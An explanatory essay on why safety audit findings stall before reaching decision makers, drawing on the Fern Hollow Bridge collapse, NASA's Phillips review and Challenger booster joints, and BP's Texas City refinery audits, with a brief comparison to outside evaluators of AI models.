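# How audit findings on safety problems stall between inspectors and decision makers

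## What has to happen after an inspector finds a safety problem

Bridge inspectors, bank examiners, refinery auditors and the outside evaluators who test AI models for dangerous behaviour all write reports, but a report fixes nothing until someone with the power to act on it does so. On 28 January 2022 the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park with a bus and four other vehicles on it. Inspectors had reported the damage, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded in *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) that the city had not acted on repeated recommendations from its own inspection reports. One of the board's engineers said this had gone on for more than 15 years, according to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication.

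### Terms

A *finding* is a recorded statement by an inspector, auditor or evaluator that something is unsafe or falls short of a standard. For example, a bridge inspector might write, "The drain is blocked and water is running down the steel leg." A *recommendation* is what the inspector says should be done about it, such as "Clear the drain by June." If the bridge's owner promises to send a crew in May, that is the *corrective action*, a step the organisation has committed to but may not carry out.

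*Closure* is the recorded decision that a finding needs no further work, whether or not the hazard is gone. A clerk can close the drain finding based on a signed work order while the drain is still blocked. Even an honest closure may cover less than it seems to. The NTSB had urged the Federal Highway Administration to develop a process for bridge owners to identify and carry out follow-up work on bridges with the same type of steel as the Fern Hollow Bridge. *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* (2024) explains that the NTSB marked this recommendation "Closed–Acceptable Action" because the agency had moved promptly. The closure did not depend on whether any given owner then repaired a bridge.

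*Escalation* means passing a finding to someone with more authority because the person who has it cannot or will not resolve it. The *auditee* is the organisation being inspected. The *decision maker* is the person or body with the authority and money to remove the hazard or stop the activity, and is often not the person who opens the report. An *oversight body*, such as a regulator, a board committee or a legislature, has the right to check that the auditee acts on its findings.

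### Who does the inspecting

How far an inspector can pursue a finding depends a good deal on who pays the inspector and what the law or a contract allows. The arrangements below are typical, but there are many local exceptions.

| | Paid by | Reports to | Can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The auditee, as an employee | Senior management, and often a committee of the board | Access to records and staff, as far as the board backs it; no repairs |
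| Hired third-party auditor | Usually the auditee, under contract | The client, sometimes also a regulator or certifying body | No repairs, but can refuse a certificate |
| Government inspector | The state, from taxes or from fees on the industry | A public agency | Whatever statute allows: entry, documents, fines, sometimes a shutdown |
| AI evaluator | The developer, donors or a government | Usually the developer first, and the public if the agreement allows | Usually nothing; access rests on the developer's consent |

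Payment matters because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to write a lenient report. Economists have tested whether this happens among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Legal power matters too, but only if the inspector uses it. Internal auditors are the least independent of the four. Their one practical advantage is that they still work there six months later and can go and look at the drain.

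The AI evaluator's position is the least settled. Evaluators may be a developer's own staff, contractors, non-profit groups or government institutes, so two people running the same test on the same model may have quite different ways to reach a decision maker. An evaluator who has no statutory powers and gets no answer can publish, if the contract permits it, or complain to someone who has those powers.

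### Seven steps, and what they multiply to

A finding leads to a safer bridge, hospital or AI model only if people complete a series of steps. Someone has to write it down and grade its severity, so that a blocked drain doesn't get the same priority as a faded road sign. Someone has to send it, and the recipient has to understand it, which can be difficult when an engineer writes for a finance director. The finding then has to reach a person with authority and money, and that person has to act. Finally, someone has to go back and check that the hazard is gone.

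The grade given to a finding determines much of what happens next. National clinical audits in England, which compare hospitals' results, flag outliers at two levels, "alert" and "alarm". In *Culture follows structure* (2026), Ted Baker, chair of England's health safety investigation body and a former chief inspector of hospitals, argues that an alert should lead to local inquiry without immediate outside sanction, and an alarm to formal accountability. He thinks treating both alike leads hospitals to manage the data instead of learning from it.

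Baker worries most about the fifth step, getting the finding to someone with authority and money. In the health service, audit findings sit in one body's reports, investigation findings in another's and incident data in each hospital's own system, and nobody consistently puts them together. He writes that audit will often produce "insight without impact" unless findings enter a process in which somebody is accountable for acting on them.

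After an inspector writes down a finding, it still has to pass through six handovers. If each handover succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9^6, or about 53%. At 95% each, it is about 74%. For 90% of findings to get all the way through, each handover would need to work about 98.3% of the time. If five handovers work 95% of the time and one works only 50% of the time, the overall chance falls to 39%, and perfecting the other five would raise it only to 50%.

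These calculations assume that the steps fail independently of one another, but real failures cluster. Suppose that half of all findings arise in well-run organisations, where each handover works 99% of the time, and half in badly run ones, where it works 81% of the time. The average for each handover is still 90%, but the well-run organisations complete about 94% of their findings and the badly run ones about 28%, which makes 61% overall. Clustering raises the overall completion rate a little and concentrates nearly all the losses in the badly run organisations.

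It also limits what repetition can achieve. If every attempt had an independent 53% chance of success, a finding that an inspector filed five years running would fail all five times only about 2% of the time. But when the same report goes to the same office and that office still has no money, the fifth attempt is about as likely to fail as the first. A single bridge cannot prove this, since a few among many thousands will have bad luck. The record of Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust notorious for poor care in the 2000s, is harder to attribute to luck. Dixon-Woods and Martin recount in *Organisational culture* that staff there submitted over 900 incident reports on understaffing and other safety concerns, and the trust neglected them.

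### Why people hold bad news back

One likely cause is what psychologists call the "MUM effect" (from keeping mum about undesirable messages), which is people's reluctance to pass on bad news to the person it concerns. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported it in 1970, and *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. Each of 36 participants was busy with a dummy task when an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was not in the room, should call home. The news waiting there was good in some cases and bad in others. The experimenters then left, and an accomplice playing the missing participant walked in.

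Thirty-five of the 36 told him that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him that it was good. When it was bad, only 26% told him so, even after he had asked whether they knew anything else about the call. A safety report can fail in the same way if the memo reaches decision makers but doesn't tell them how severe the problem is.

In a 1972 follow-up, which Head and colleagues also describe, participants met either the person the news was for or a neutral bystander. Of those who met the bystander, 85% passed on the news, whether it was good or bad. Of those who met the person concerned, everyone passed it on when it was good, but only half did when it was bad. The reluctance seems to depend on facing the person the news will hurt. In an inspection, that person is usually the manager responsible for the fault, who also most needs to hear about it.

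Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. Some hold that people dread causing distress, others that they fear looking bad. An experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, described in *The MUM Effect* by the consultancy The Decision Lab, supports the second explanation. Participants who had to deliver test results were slower with bad results than with good ones only when they believed that the test-taker could see them. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found more support for the first. He asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score. Among the 309 whom he analysed, reluctance to share it averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale for a failing score and 2.27 for a passing one, and fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did. But these students only imagined the conversation,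 and a friend who fails an exam has little reason to blame the person who reports the score. A manager who has just learned that his plant must shut may be more likely to blame whoever tells him. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which people who imagined receiving a bad biopsy result rated the nurse who delivered it as less likeable, but not the nurse who booked the next appointment.

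Most of this evidence comes from studies of students with little at stake, though the effect has also appeared outside the laboratory. In the 1979 field experiment *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders were more likely to return cards with good news than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

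An experiment by Head and colleagues suggests that a clear duty to report makes bad news less awkward to deliver, which is encouraging for anyone designing an audit. Students played middle managers with explicit instructions to pass budget decisions down to their subordinates. The researchers expected the managers to use memos to avoid meeting subordinates when the decision was a refusal, but the managers chose to meet face to face. Because everyone was told to deliver the news, the experiment could not show how many would otherwise have kept quiet. Similarly, in a questionnaire study of more than 300 employees at a large public utility, summarised by The Decision Lab, people who were unsure of their role distorted more of what they passed upward, and people who trusted their supervisor distorted less. An inspector has a clear duty to report bad news, but the deputy manager who summarises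 forty pages for the board may not, so the MUM effect probably does more harm in the summary than in the inspector's own record.

### Managers who would rather not know

Whether a safety problem gets passed on depends on the manager who hears about it as well as the person who reports it, and some managers make it plain that they want good news. Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service*, studied hospitals and other health organisations between 2010 and 2012. They interviewed more than 300 people, from national officials to ward staff, spent over 650 hours observing care, and reviewed 793 sets of minutes from 71 boards. They distinguished two kinds of behaviour in managers.

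*Comfort-seeking* managers look for reassurance that all is well. They rely on a narrow range of data, concentrate on showing outsiders that they comply, and may dismiss critical staff as "whining". *Problem-sensing* managers look for weaknesses. Besides using the compulsory measures, they listen to patients and staff, make unannounced visits, and shadow staff or temporarily swap roles with them. The difference also affects how managers respond to a fault. Comfort-seeking managers tended to blame quality problems on the behaviour of frontline staff, whereas staff pointed to thin staffing, poor leadership and unreliable systems. A corrective action based on the managers' diagnosis, such as retraining nurses, can leave the hazard in place.

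Neither label fits an organisation permanently, and Dixon-Woods and Martin later described the two as ends of a spectrum. They also warn against mistaking activity for action, since a manager can make many unannounced visits and do nothing about the problems found. Dixon-Woods and colleagues give a well-informed description of how bad news gets lost in an organisation, but their evidence for the contrast between the two styles of management is broad and imprecise. They combined their material by discussion and interpretation, printed very little of the underlying data, and did not measure how many findings each style loses.

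Baker, by contrast, regards staff silence as a rational response to organisations where speaking up changes nothing. He thinks that thirty years of telling the health service to change its culture have failed because nobody changed who is accountable for what. His essay relies on experience rather than data, and the body he chairs has itself recommended compulsory safety management systems. Still, his argument fits the experiments on assigned roles better than an appeal to staff to be braver would.

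### When leaving a finding alone is reasonable

Organisations also have defensible reasons for not acting. Executives told Dixon-Woods and colleagues that many outside bodies imposed targets and standards and requested data, often asking for the same information in different formats. The researchers used the term "priority thickets" for these overlapping goals, which take up attention without giving direction. Some organisations responded by adding rules and forms, mostly to show compliance. Another audit with thirty more findings could make such an organisation less safe by taking up more attention.

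Some findings are wrong. An inspector may misread a gauge, an evaluator's test may have a bug, or a standard may be out of date. Others are correct but trivial, would cost more to fix than the hazard justifies, or call for a repair that is itself dangerous. An organisation with 300 open findings and money to fix 60 will leave 240 unfixed, however well its managers listen. After an accident, the finding that mattered looks obvious. Investigators work backwards from the accident and seldom count the ignored findings that never led to harm, so case histories make inaction look more foolish than it often was at the time.

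Refusing to act on a finding is different from letting it stall. A decision maker who reads a finding, understands the hazard, and records why the money should go elsewhere has done the job, even if the judgement turns out badly. In a stall, nobody with authority makes that judgement, and the finding sits in a tracking system or reappears in next year's report. A *duty to reply* is a rule that the recipient of a finding must answer by a deadline, stating what it will do or why it refuses. This turns some stalls into refusals that an oversight body can question. It also adds paperwork, which would pile up if the duty covered problems as minor as every faded road sign.

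## NASA and its contractors: the Phillips review of 1965 and the Challenger booster joints

In December 1965 NASA sent its largest contractor a letter with highly critical findings and asked for an answer within six weeks. The contractor reorganised itself and largely satisfied General Phillips, who had written the letter. On 27 January 1967 a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in a spacecraft the company had built. When senators later asked about the findings, the head of NASA said he did not know which findings they meant.

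### The Phillips review

NASA's contractor North American Aviation was building the Apollo command and service modules, which would carry astronauts to the moon, and the S-II, the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. Both projects were late and over budget. Major General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo from NASA headquarters, led a team that reviewed the company's operations from 22 November to 6 December 1965. On 19 December he wrote to the company's president, J. Leland Atwood, that he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance" (Phillips 1965, *Phillips Report*). George Mueller, Phillips's superior, sent a harsher letter the same day.

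Most of the findings concerned schedule, cost and management. The company had rescheduled one S-II test article five times and lost more than a year on it, and its cost estimate for ten S-II stages had more than tripled. Each of the two programme managers directly controlled less than half of the labour on his programme. Senior managers could not see how far behind the work was, because the company changed its plans to match its performance. The team also criticised quality. Government inspectors kept finding defects that the company's inspectors had missed, and hardware left the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do.

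Phillips asked Atwood to say by the end of January what he would do, and planned to bring the team back in March. The request in effect required a reply, and it came from a customer that could withhold money. The team recommended that NASA delay an incentive contract for the S-II until the programme was under control.

North American described what it did next in hearings published as the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967). Atwood formed a group of senior executives to work through the notes item by item. The company appointed new chief engineers for both programmes, a new manager for the S-II and a new head of quality from another division. It divided the work into packages, each with its own budget and schedule, and created a vice president to report on progress to the division's president. The division's workforce in Southern California fell from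 28,000 in April 1966 to 22,000 by December, partly because the busiest phase had passed. Mueller had urged Atwood to look hard at the competence of people in the "upper echelons", but Atwood did not replace the head of the division, Harrison Storms, until after the fire.

Phillips's team went back in April 1966. Phillips later testified that he had "reasonably good confidence" that spring in how the company was carrying out his recommendations. But when Senator Spessard Holland asked for a written statement of which findings NASA considered settled, Atwood could remember only a spoken briefing with some charts. The company's records showed no further meeting with the team. Holland objected that the committee had no record of which complaints the company had satisfied. In effect, Phillips and his colleagues had ended the review based on an overall impression and left day-to-day supervision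 to NASA's programme manager.

That impression may have been fair for the company as a whole, but it was less so for the spacecraft that burned. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter from NASA's history of its Florida launch centre, records that North American had not finished 113 significant engineering orders when it delivered spacecraft 012 in August 1966. Eight months earlier, Phillips had called the practice of shipping unfinished hardware unsatisfactory. With a written list of which findings had been closed, someone could at least have asked why the practice was continuing.

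### What Webb had not heard

Phillips had briefed Mueller and NASA's deputy administrator, Robert Seamans, on the review, but no one formally briefed the administrator, James Webb. Webb learned of it from Senator Walter Mondale, a junior member of the Senate space committee, who raised the "Phillips report" at a hearing in February 1967. Webb said he did not know what Mondale meant. Mondale had heard about the report from Jules Bergman, an ABC News reporter who had seen a copy at NASA headquarters.

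Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel, recalled in a 1999 interview printed in The Space Review's *Rashomon’s fire* that Phillips's assistant brought him some documents two or three minutes before he had to leave for the hearing. Dembling said he would read them when he got back. They turned out to be a binder of separate team reports that somebody had put together and labelled "Phillips Report". Mueller had not recognised that name at the hearing. Webb was furious, and Phillips said afterwards that he had never used the name.

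The confusion over the name may also explain why accounts differ on whether Atwood received the notes. According to NASA's historical note, Phillips gave them to him, and the covering letter mentions ten enclosed copies. In May 1967 Senator Edward Brooke read that line to Atwood and asked whether he had received them, and Atwood replied, "I am sure we did." But in NOVA's *Interview with John Leland "Lee" Atwood*, recorded in 1998, he said that he had received a letter about a report and first saw the report itself in 1988, when a Smithsonian historian showed him a copy.

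The 1967 testimony is better evidence, since Atwood gave it only 17 months after the event and it agrees with the letter, but the two statements need not contradict each other. In 1967 he described what he had received as notes and charts "in a variety of forms", and called the reference to a Phillips report "a matter of definition". In 1998 he remembered the report as five pages from Phillips to Mueller, which does not match the long set of notes addressed to Atwood. He probably used the notes and never saw the binder, although he may have forgotten it after three decades. Either way, the findings reached his company, and his executives acted on them.

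NASA regarded the review as ordinary business between a customer and a contractor. In the excerpt published as *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences called the review proper management and praised its thoroughness, but could not see why NASA's own centres had let matters deteriorate so far before acting. The committee also thought NASA should have told it about the situation, and Senator Mondale, writing separately, accused the agency of evasiveness.

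Phillips and Mueller had enough authority over the contractor to demand repairs without Webb's knowledge, but his ignorance deprived the oversight bodies of a chance to check them. If Congress had known in 1966 that the Apollo director had lost confidence in the spacecraft's builder, a member could have asked for proof of improvement before astronauts boarded. Instead, the people who judged that the contractor had recovered had a schedule that depended on its recovery.

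### Thomas Baron's reports

North American also had a critic among its own employees, Thomas Baron, a quality inspector at the Florida launch site. He joined the Apollo programme in September 1965 and began keeping notes that November. In testimony to a House subcommittee, reproduced in The Space Review's *After the fire*, he said he had sent letters and reports up through his lead man and assistant supervisors almost daily, so many that his supervisor ran out of forms. He said he did not know whether any had reached the top.

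Baron's complaints began to move up through NASA in December 1966, when he was in hospital and shared a room with a technical writer for the agency. The roommate told a NASA quality official, and that evening Rocco Petrone, who ran launch operations, sent an investigator, John Brooks, to find Baron. Baron complained to Brooks of poor workmanship, dirty work areas, faulty installation, improper testing and unauthorised departures from specifications. NASA managers judged these to be mainly North American's internal problems and asked the company to investigate and report back. According to American Spacecraft, company officials arranged to interview Baron on 23 December and told Petrone about the interview by 4 January, but sent his office no written report. On 5 January a company spokesman said that North American was dismissing Baron.

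Baron gave Brooks a 57-page report on 24 January. Petrone received a copy on the 26th. The fire broke out the next evening.

NASA therefore took Baron more seriously than the legend about him suggests. Part of his difficulty was in ranking problems by seriousness. John Hansel, the company's quality chief in Florida and the man Baron most wanted to reach, called him conscientious and agreed that most of the discrepancies he alleged were real, but thought him too much of a perfectionist. A NASA engineer joked that if the agency had acted on all of Baron's reports, it would not have put a man on the moon until 2069. When Representative John Wydler asked Baron to name his most serious charge, he could not choose one. He also said, when asked, that none of the deficiencies affected the immediate safety of a crew.

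Baron damaged his credibility further by repeating hearsay. He testified on 21 April 1967 that a technician named Holmburg had told him he knew what caused the fire. North American's representative found Holmburg, who came into the room and denied it. Members of the subcommittee questioned Baron about his doctors, his nerves and his spelling of an astronaut's name. Yet Wydler recalled that North American had testified that Baron was about half right. The chairman, Olin Teague, told Baron that his efforts had made the company search its procedures.

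By then Baron had written a second report, which he said was 500 pages long, and he asked the subcommittee to print it. Wydler said that members would decide after seeing it. Six days later Baron died when a train struck his car, and suspicion about his death has overshadowed what he wrote. Even if North American was right that half his charges were valid, the invalid ones were no reason to leave the rest with a supervisor. When an inspector files everything at the same priority, someone above him needs to sort it, and nobody at North American was doing that until an outsider asked.

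### Whether either warning bore on the fire

The evidence for a direct link between Phillips's findings and the fire is weak. NASA's review board concluded that a minor fault in equipment or wiring had probably started the fire, but it could not identify the fault. The cabin held pure oxygen and a lot of combustible material. The inner hatch opened inwards, and pressure from the fire held it shut. No fire or rescue teams stood by, because NASA's criteria for a hazardous test covered hazards such as fuelled rockets and explosives, and this rocket was unfuelled. None of these dangers appears in Phillips's main findings. NASA witnesses told the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences that the findings were unrelated to the accident. American Spacecraft presents this as the committee's own conclusion, but the committee listed it as testimony, in the passage on contractor relations.

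A looser link between Phillips's findings and the fire is harder to dismiss. The review board also found deficiencies in the command module's design, workmanship and quality control. When Brooke asked whether the board had repeated anything from Phillips's review, North American's Apollo manager, Dale Myers, conceded that there were similarities but said the company's records showed major improvement since 1965. Atwood insisted that the deficiencies were different. After the fire, investigators found a wrench socket in the spacecraft, and the company discovered that its staff had not been keeping the tool logs properly. The socket is evidence of poor discipline, but it doesn't explain the fire, because it lay in an area the board did not regard as a primary source of ignition. Accounts still differ on how much weight to give such evidence. The catalogue entry for Atwood's 1998 interview describes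 the faults Phillips's review identified as "resulting in the fire", which goes well beyond what the investigators established.

Other people had warned about the actual hazard. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, surveyed cabin atmospheres for NASA and cautioned that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in pure oxygen. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, wrote in a professional journal that the fire risk was especially great on the launch pad. Oxygen fires then broke out at several test sites. But the warnings appeared in a literature survey and a journal article, and neither was a finding about spacecraft 012 that somebody had to answer. The officials who classified tests kept using criteria that left out pure oxygen. Phillips's findings did have an addressee and a deadline, but they concerned other problems.

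### Scorched seals in the shuttle's boosters

Nineteen years later, on 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. This time, inspectors had repeatedly found the fault that destroyed the vehicle, starting more than four years before the launch.

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made them in segments, which workers stacked and joined in Florida. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint against burning gas. After each launch the boosters parachuted into the sea, and engineers took them apart and inspected them.

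The Rogers Commission traced the joint's history in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Tests in 1977 had shown that pressure at ignition bent the joint slightly open, which could leave the second ring unable to seal. NASA nevertheless classified the joint in 1980 as Criticality 1R, meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle but that a backup existed. In December 1982 it changed the classification to Criticality 1, meaning that a single failure could kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, but headquarters waived this rule in March 1983 and flights continued. Many engineers and managers went on treating the second ring as a backup. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, still listed the joint as 1R in its problem-tracking system five weeks after the accident.

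Hot gas first damaged a primary O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, eroding it to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody reported the damage at the headquarters readiness review for the next flight. Damage became more common in 1984. Thiokol calculated the deepest erosion it thought possible, and tests suggested that a ring would still seal after losing slightly more than that. Engineers could therefore describe each new case as within past experience and a safety margin.

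Two flights in 1985 cast doubt on this reasoning. In January, after the coldest launch up to then, inspectors found soot beyond the primary ring in two joints, which meant that gas had got past it. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely. The presentation at the headquarters review on 21 February left out the cold and mentioned the damage only once, as acceptable. After a flight in April, inspectors found that gas had burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and begun to erode the second ring.

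Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint, NASA's formal marker for a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. He waived it for each of the next six flights. Thiokol later asked Marshall to close the problem, although nobody had fixed the joint. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, the staff who ran Marshall's tracking system entered the problem as closed. Mulloy told the commission that this entry was a mistake and that it kept the constraint from coming up in the last readiness review.

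On 31 July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, warning that a joint failure could kill people and asking for a dedicated team. The company set one up but gave it little support. In October, Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a memo about the team's delays with the word "HELP!"

Thiokol and Marshall staff took the finding to headquarters on 19 August 1985, when they briefed Michael Weeks, a senior official there, on the whole history of erosion. They said that the lack of a reliable second seal was the most critical concern and that engineers should fix it as soon as possible. They also said it was safe to keep flying in the meantime, provided that technicians checked the joints for leaks and assembled them properly. After the briefing, headquarters officials let the flights continue.

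### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The day before the launch, forecasters expected the temperature in Florida to fall to about 18°F overnight. Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with managers at Marshall and at the launch site. Boisjoly and others argued that cold rubber would take longer to spring back and close the gap. Lund recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight.

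Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, which did have a weakness. Soot had got past a seal on the 53°F flight, but also on one at 75°F. The engineers compared only flights with damage that night. The commission later added the flights without damage and found a much clearer pattern. All four launches with joints below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer launches.

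Thiokol's people left the line to confer. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation while Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson still objected. Thiokol came back on the line and told Marshall that the evidence was inconclusive and that the launch could go ahead. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the director of Marshall about the discussion, but not the two NASA officials above Marshall whose approval the launch needed.

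NASA numbered its review levels from the contractor, at Level IV, up to headquarters, at Level I. The joint finding changed as it climbed:

| Level | What people there passed up | What they left out or let drop |
|---|---|---|
| IV: Thiokol, Utah | Damage reports after flights; the effect of cold, in February 1985; on 27 January, first advice against launching and then approval | Boisjoly's July memo, which stayed inside the company; the engineers' continued opposition after the managers reversed the advice |
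| III: Marshall, Alabama | Brief statements that erosion was acceptable; the full history of damage, in August 1985 | The effect of cold, in the February 1985 review; the launch constraint and its six waivers; the teleconference |
| II: Johnson Space Center, Texas (Arnold Aldrich) | Approval of the launch | Nothing about the constraint or the teleconference, since nobody had told Aldrich of either |
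| I: Headquarters (Jesse Moore) | The decision to launch | The August briefing, which led to no halt in flights |

### Two explanations and their remedies

The Rogers Commission called the decision-making process flawed. It found that the officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it, that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it, or that the joint had a recent history of problems. The Commission thought the officials would probably have waited if they had known. It was also troubled by an apparent tendency at Marshall to keep serious problems to itself instead of reporting them up.

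If this is right, the remedy is to get the facts to top officials. The commission recommended that NASA set a policy on how managers impose and remove launch constraints, record its readiness reviews, and create a safety office whose head would report directly to the administrator. It also wanted NASA to end Marshall's tendency to isolate itself, by changing personnel, organisation, training or all three.

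The commission's own chronology complicates its argument about poor communication. Officials at headquarters had heard the history of erosion in August, and the commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology emphasized this in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), arguing that the underlying problem was years of poor technical judgement by senior people at NASA and Thiokol rather than poor communication.

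The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade on the records and interviews behind *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She came to believe that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Waivers were a recognised procedure, engineers had supplied an analysis each time, and Marshall's managers thought the teleconference had settled a matter within their authority.

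She called the first part of her explanation the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers see something that the design did not allow for, such as a scorched ring. They study it, find a reason to think it tolerable, and fly again. When the flight succeeds, they come to treat the scorched ring as normal, and they judge the next, slightly worse case against that norm instead of the original design. No single step looks reckless to them, but over several years they come to accept what they would have rejected at the start.

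Vaughan called the second part *structural secrecy*, meaning that the way an organisation divides up its work and information can keep people from understanding a danger even when nobody is hiding it. A readiness review at Thiokol covered a booster, while one at headquarters covered the whole shuttle, so presenters had to cut their material at every level. At the top, the joint might get a single line, and officials depended on the specialists below to know what it meant. The reluctance to pass on bad news may have made this worse, but even candid managers would have had to cut material.

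Her account explains the August briefing better than the commission's does. Weeks received the data together with an expert conclusion that flying was safe, so more data of the same kind would probably not have changed his mind. Her account explains the night before the launch less well. By then the contractor had put a recommendation against launching in writing, and two Marshall managers chose not to mention it to Aldrich or Moore. McDonald also argued that the cold took the motor outside the temperatures for which Thiokol had qualified it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone followed the rules. The idea of normalisation is also hard to use in practice, because engineers who correctly learn that an anomaly is harmless go through the same steps as engineers who gradually come to accept a dangerous one. An auditor watching them may be unable to tell which is happening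 until something breaks.

If Vaughan is right, replacing Marshall's managers would have achieved little, because their successors would have inherited the same reviews, schedule and accumulated waivers. A rule that every finding must go to the top would not have helped much either, because the people there would have received the reassurance along with the finding. Someone outside the project would have needed the authority to check whether the joint met the original requirement and to refuse the next waiver. That person would also have needed to hear directly from the engineers who disagreed.

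The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 gave Vaughan's argument its strongest support. Insulating foam had fallen from the external tank on many flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue before a piece broke open Columbia's wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan advised, found the same pattern as in the Challenger accident. It recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's safety requirements and every waiver to them. But the board also found that the safety office set up after Challenger never had the independence or direct authority that the Rogers Commission intended. Columbia therefore shows that NASA's version of the commission's remedy failed, but not whether the full version would have worked.

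## BP's Texas City refinery: audit findings that were tracked but not fixed

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit that makes high-octane components for petrol at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. The level gauge showed a falling level as the tower filled, a separate alarm did not sound, and the sight glass was too dirty inside to read. Liquid flowed through relief valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air, and spilled out of the top of the stack. An idling vehicle probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near a work trailer, according to preliminary findings from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB (2005), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Some trailers were as close as 121 feet to the release.

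BP's own auditors, managers and consultants had been describing the refinery's dangers for years. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces their reviews and BP's response to each. Many of these findings reached senior executives, unlike the shuttle engineers' objections on the night before Challenger's launch. BP also kept databases of the resulting actions, with deadlines and completion rates.

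Engineers distinguish *personal safety*, which concerns slips, falls and similar accidents, from *process safety*, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. A refinery can have very few falls and still be at high risk of an explosion.

### The reviews of 2001 to 2005

BP ran its refineries from its London headquarters through a Refining and Marketing division. Each refinery had a leader who was accountable for its safety and profits but depended on London for much of its funding.

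| Review | What the reviewers found | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety audit, 2001 | 9% of recommendations from hazard studies still open, some since 1993; changes to plant made without a safety review | The refinery's leader, safety committee and safety departments | Auditors found the same kinds of problem in 2004 |
| Study of the site's condition, August 2002 | Over 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years; overdue inspections; serious concern about a major accident | The site director, who ordered it, and executives in London | A programme for pipes, docks and utilities; no follow-up study of the process units |
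| Analysis of how the site had declined, October 2002 | Maintenance spending cut by 41% between 1992 and 1999 | BP's refining managers | More pressure to cut spending |
| Maintenance assessment, September 2003 | The part of the refinery that later exploded fell below the minimum on 22 of 24 measures | Refinery managers, who ran it | Most repair programmes still favoured infrastructure over process units |
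| Company safety audit, September 2003 | Equipment in poor condition; overdue actions left without intervention | The site director, then internal auditors in London | Funding measures in the 2005 budget; a programme on workers' behaviour |
| London's review of 35 such audits, March 2004 | Weak leadership and accountability in 28 business units | The head of Refining and Marketing | An order to check compliance with rules mostly about personal safety |
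| Process safety audit, March 2004 | 20% of open actions overdue; design calculations missing for many relief valves, a problem known for about ten years | The same refinery managers and departments as in 2001 | Managers had still not completed the relief study for the unit that exploded |
| Survey by the Telos Group, a consultancy, January 2005 | An "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among staff | Refinery leaders, then two senior refining executives | Refinery leaders accepted the findings and asked for $41 million more in the 2006 budget |

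The site director who ordered the 2002 study took charge of the refinery in 2004. He commissioned the Telos survey of 1,080 employees because he wanted the "brutal facts". When BP's refining leaders ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, he argued that it was too deep for a plant in that condition, but he got less than half of the money restored.

BP executives in London had reasons to want lower spending. A benchmarking firm's figures showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity. A BP team calculated that the refinery produced 10% of the company's refining profits but used 18% of the capital needed for environmental and safety compliance. However, much of the increase in maintenance spending in 2003 and 2004 paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The high spending was partly a result of earlier cuts, but an executive who looked only at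 the benchmark could easily have mistaken it for waste.

Lack of money doesn't explain every lapse, because some precautions would have cost little. The refinery's rules barred staff from putting a trailer in place until they had resolved every action from its safety review. CSB investigators found that contractors had occupied one trailer since November 2004 with two actions still open and without the unit superintendent's approval. Nobody carried out another procedure, which required managers to confirm before a startup that non-essential people had left the area.

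An inspection finding had already stalled inside the refinery before a fire in March 2004. In 2003, an inspector recommended examining the outlet pipe of a furnace, but nobody did. Near the end of a maintenance shutdown, staff discovered thinning in the piping but restarted the unit without repairing it. The pipe ruptured, and the fire caused $30 million in damage. BP's investigators, who included the refinery's maintenance manager, wrote that "Bad news is not encouraged" and that incentives might lead people to hide mistakes.

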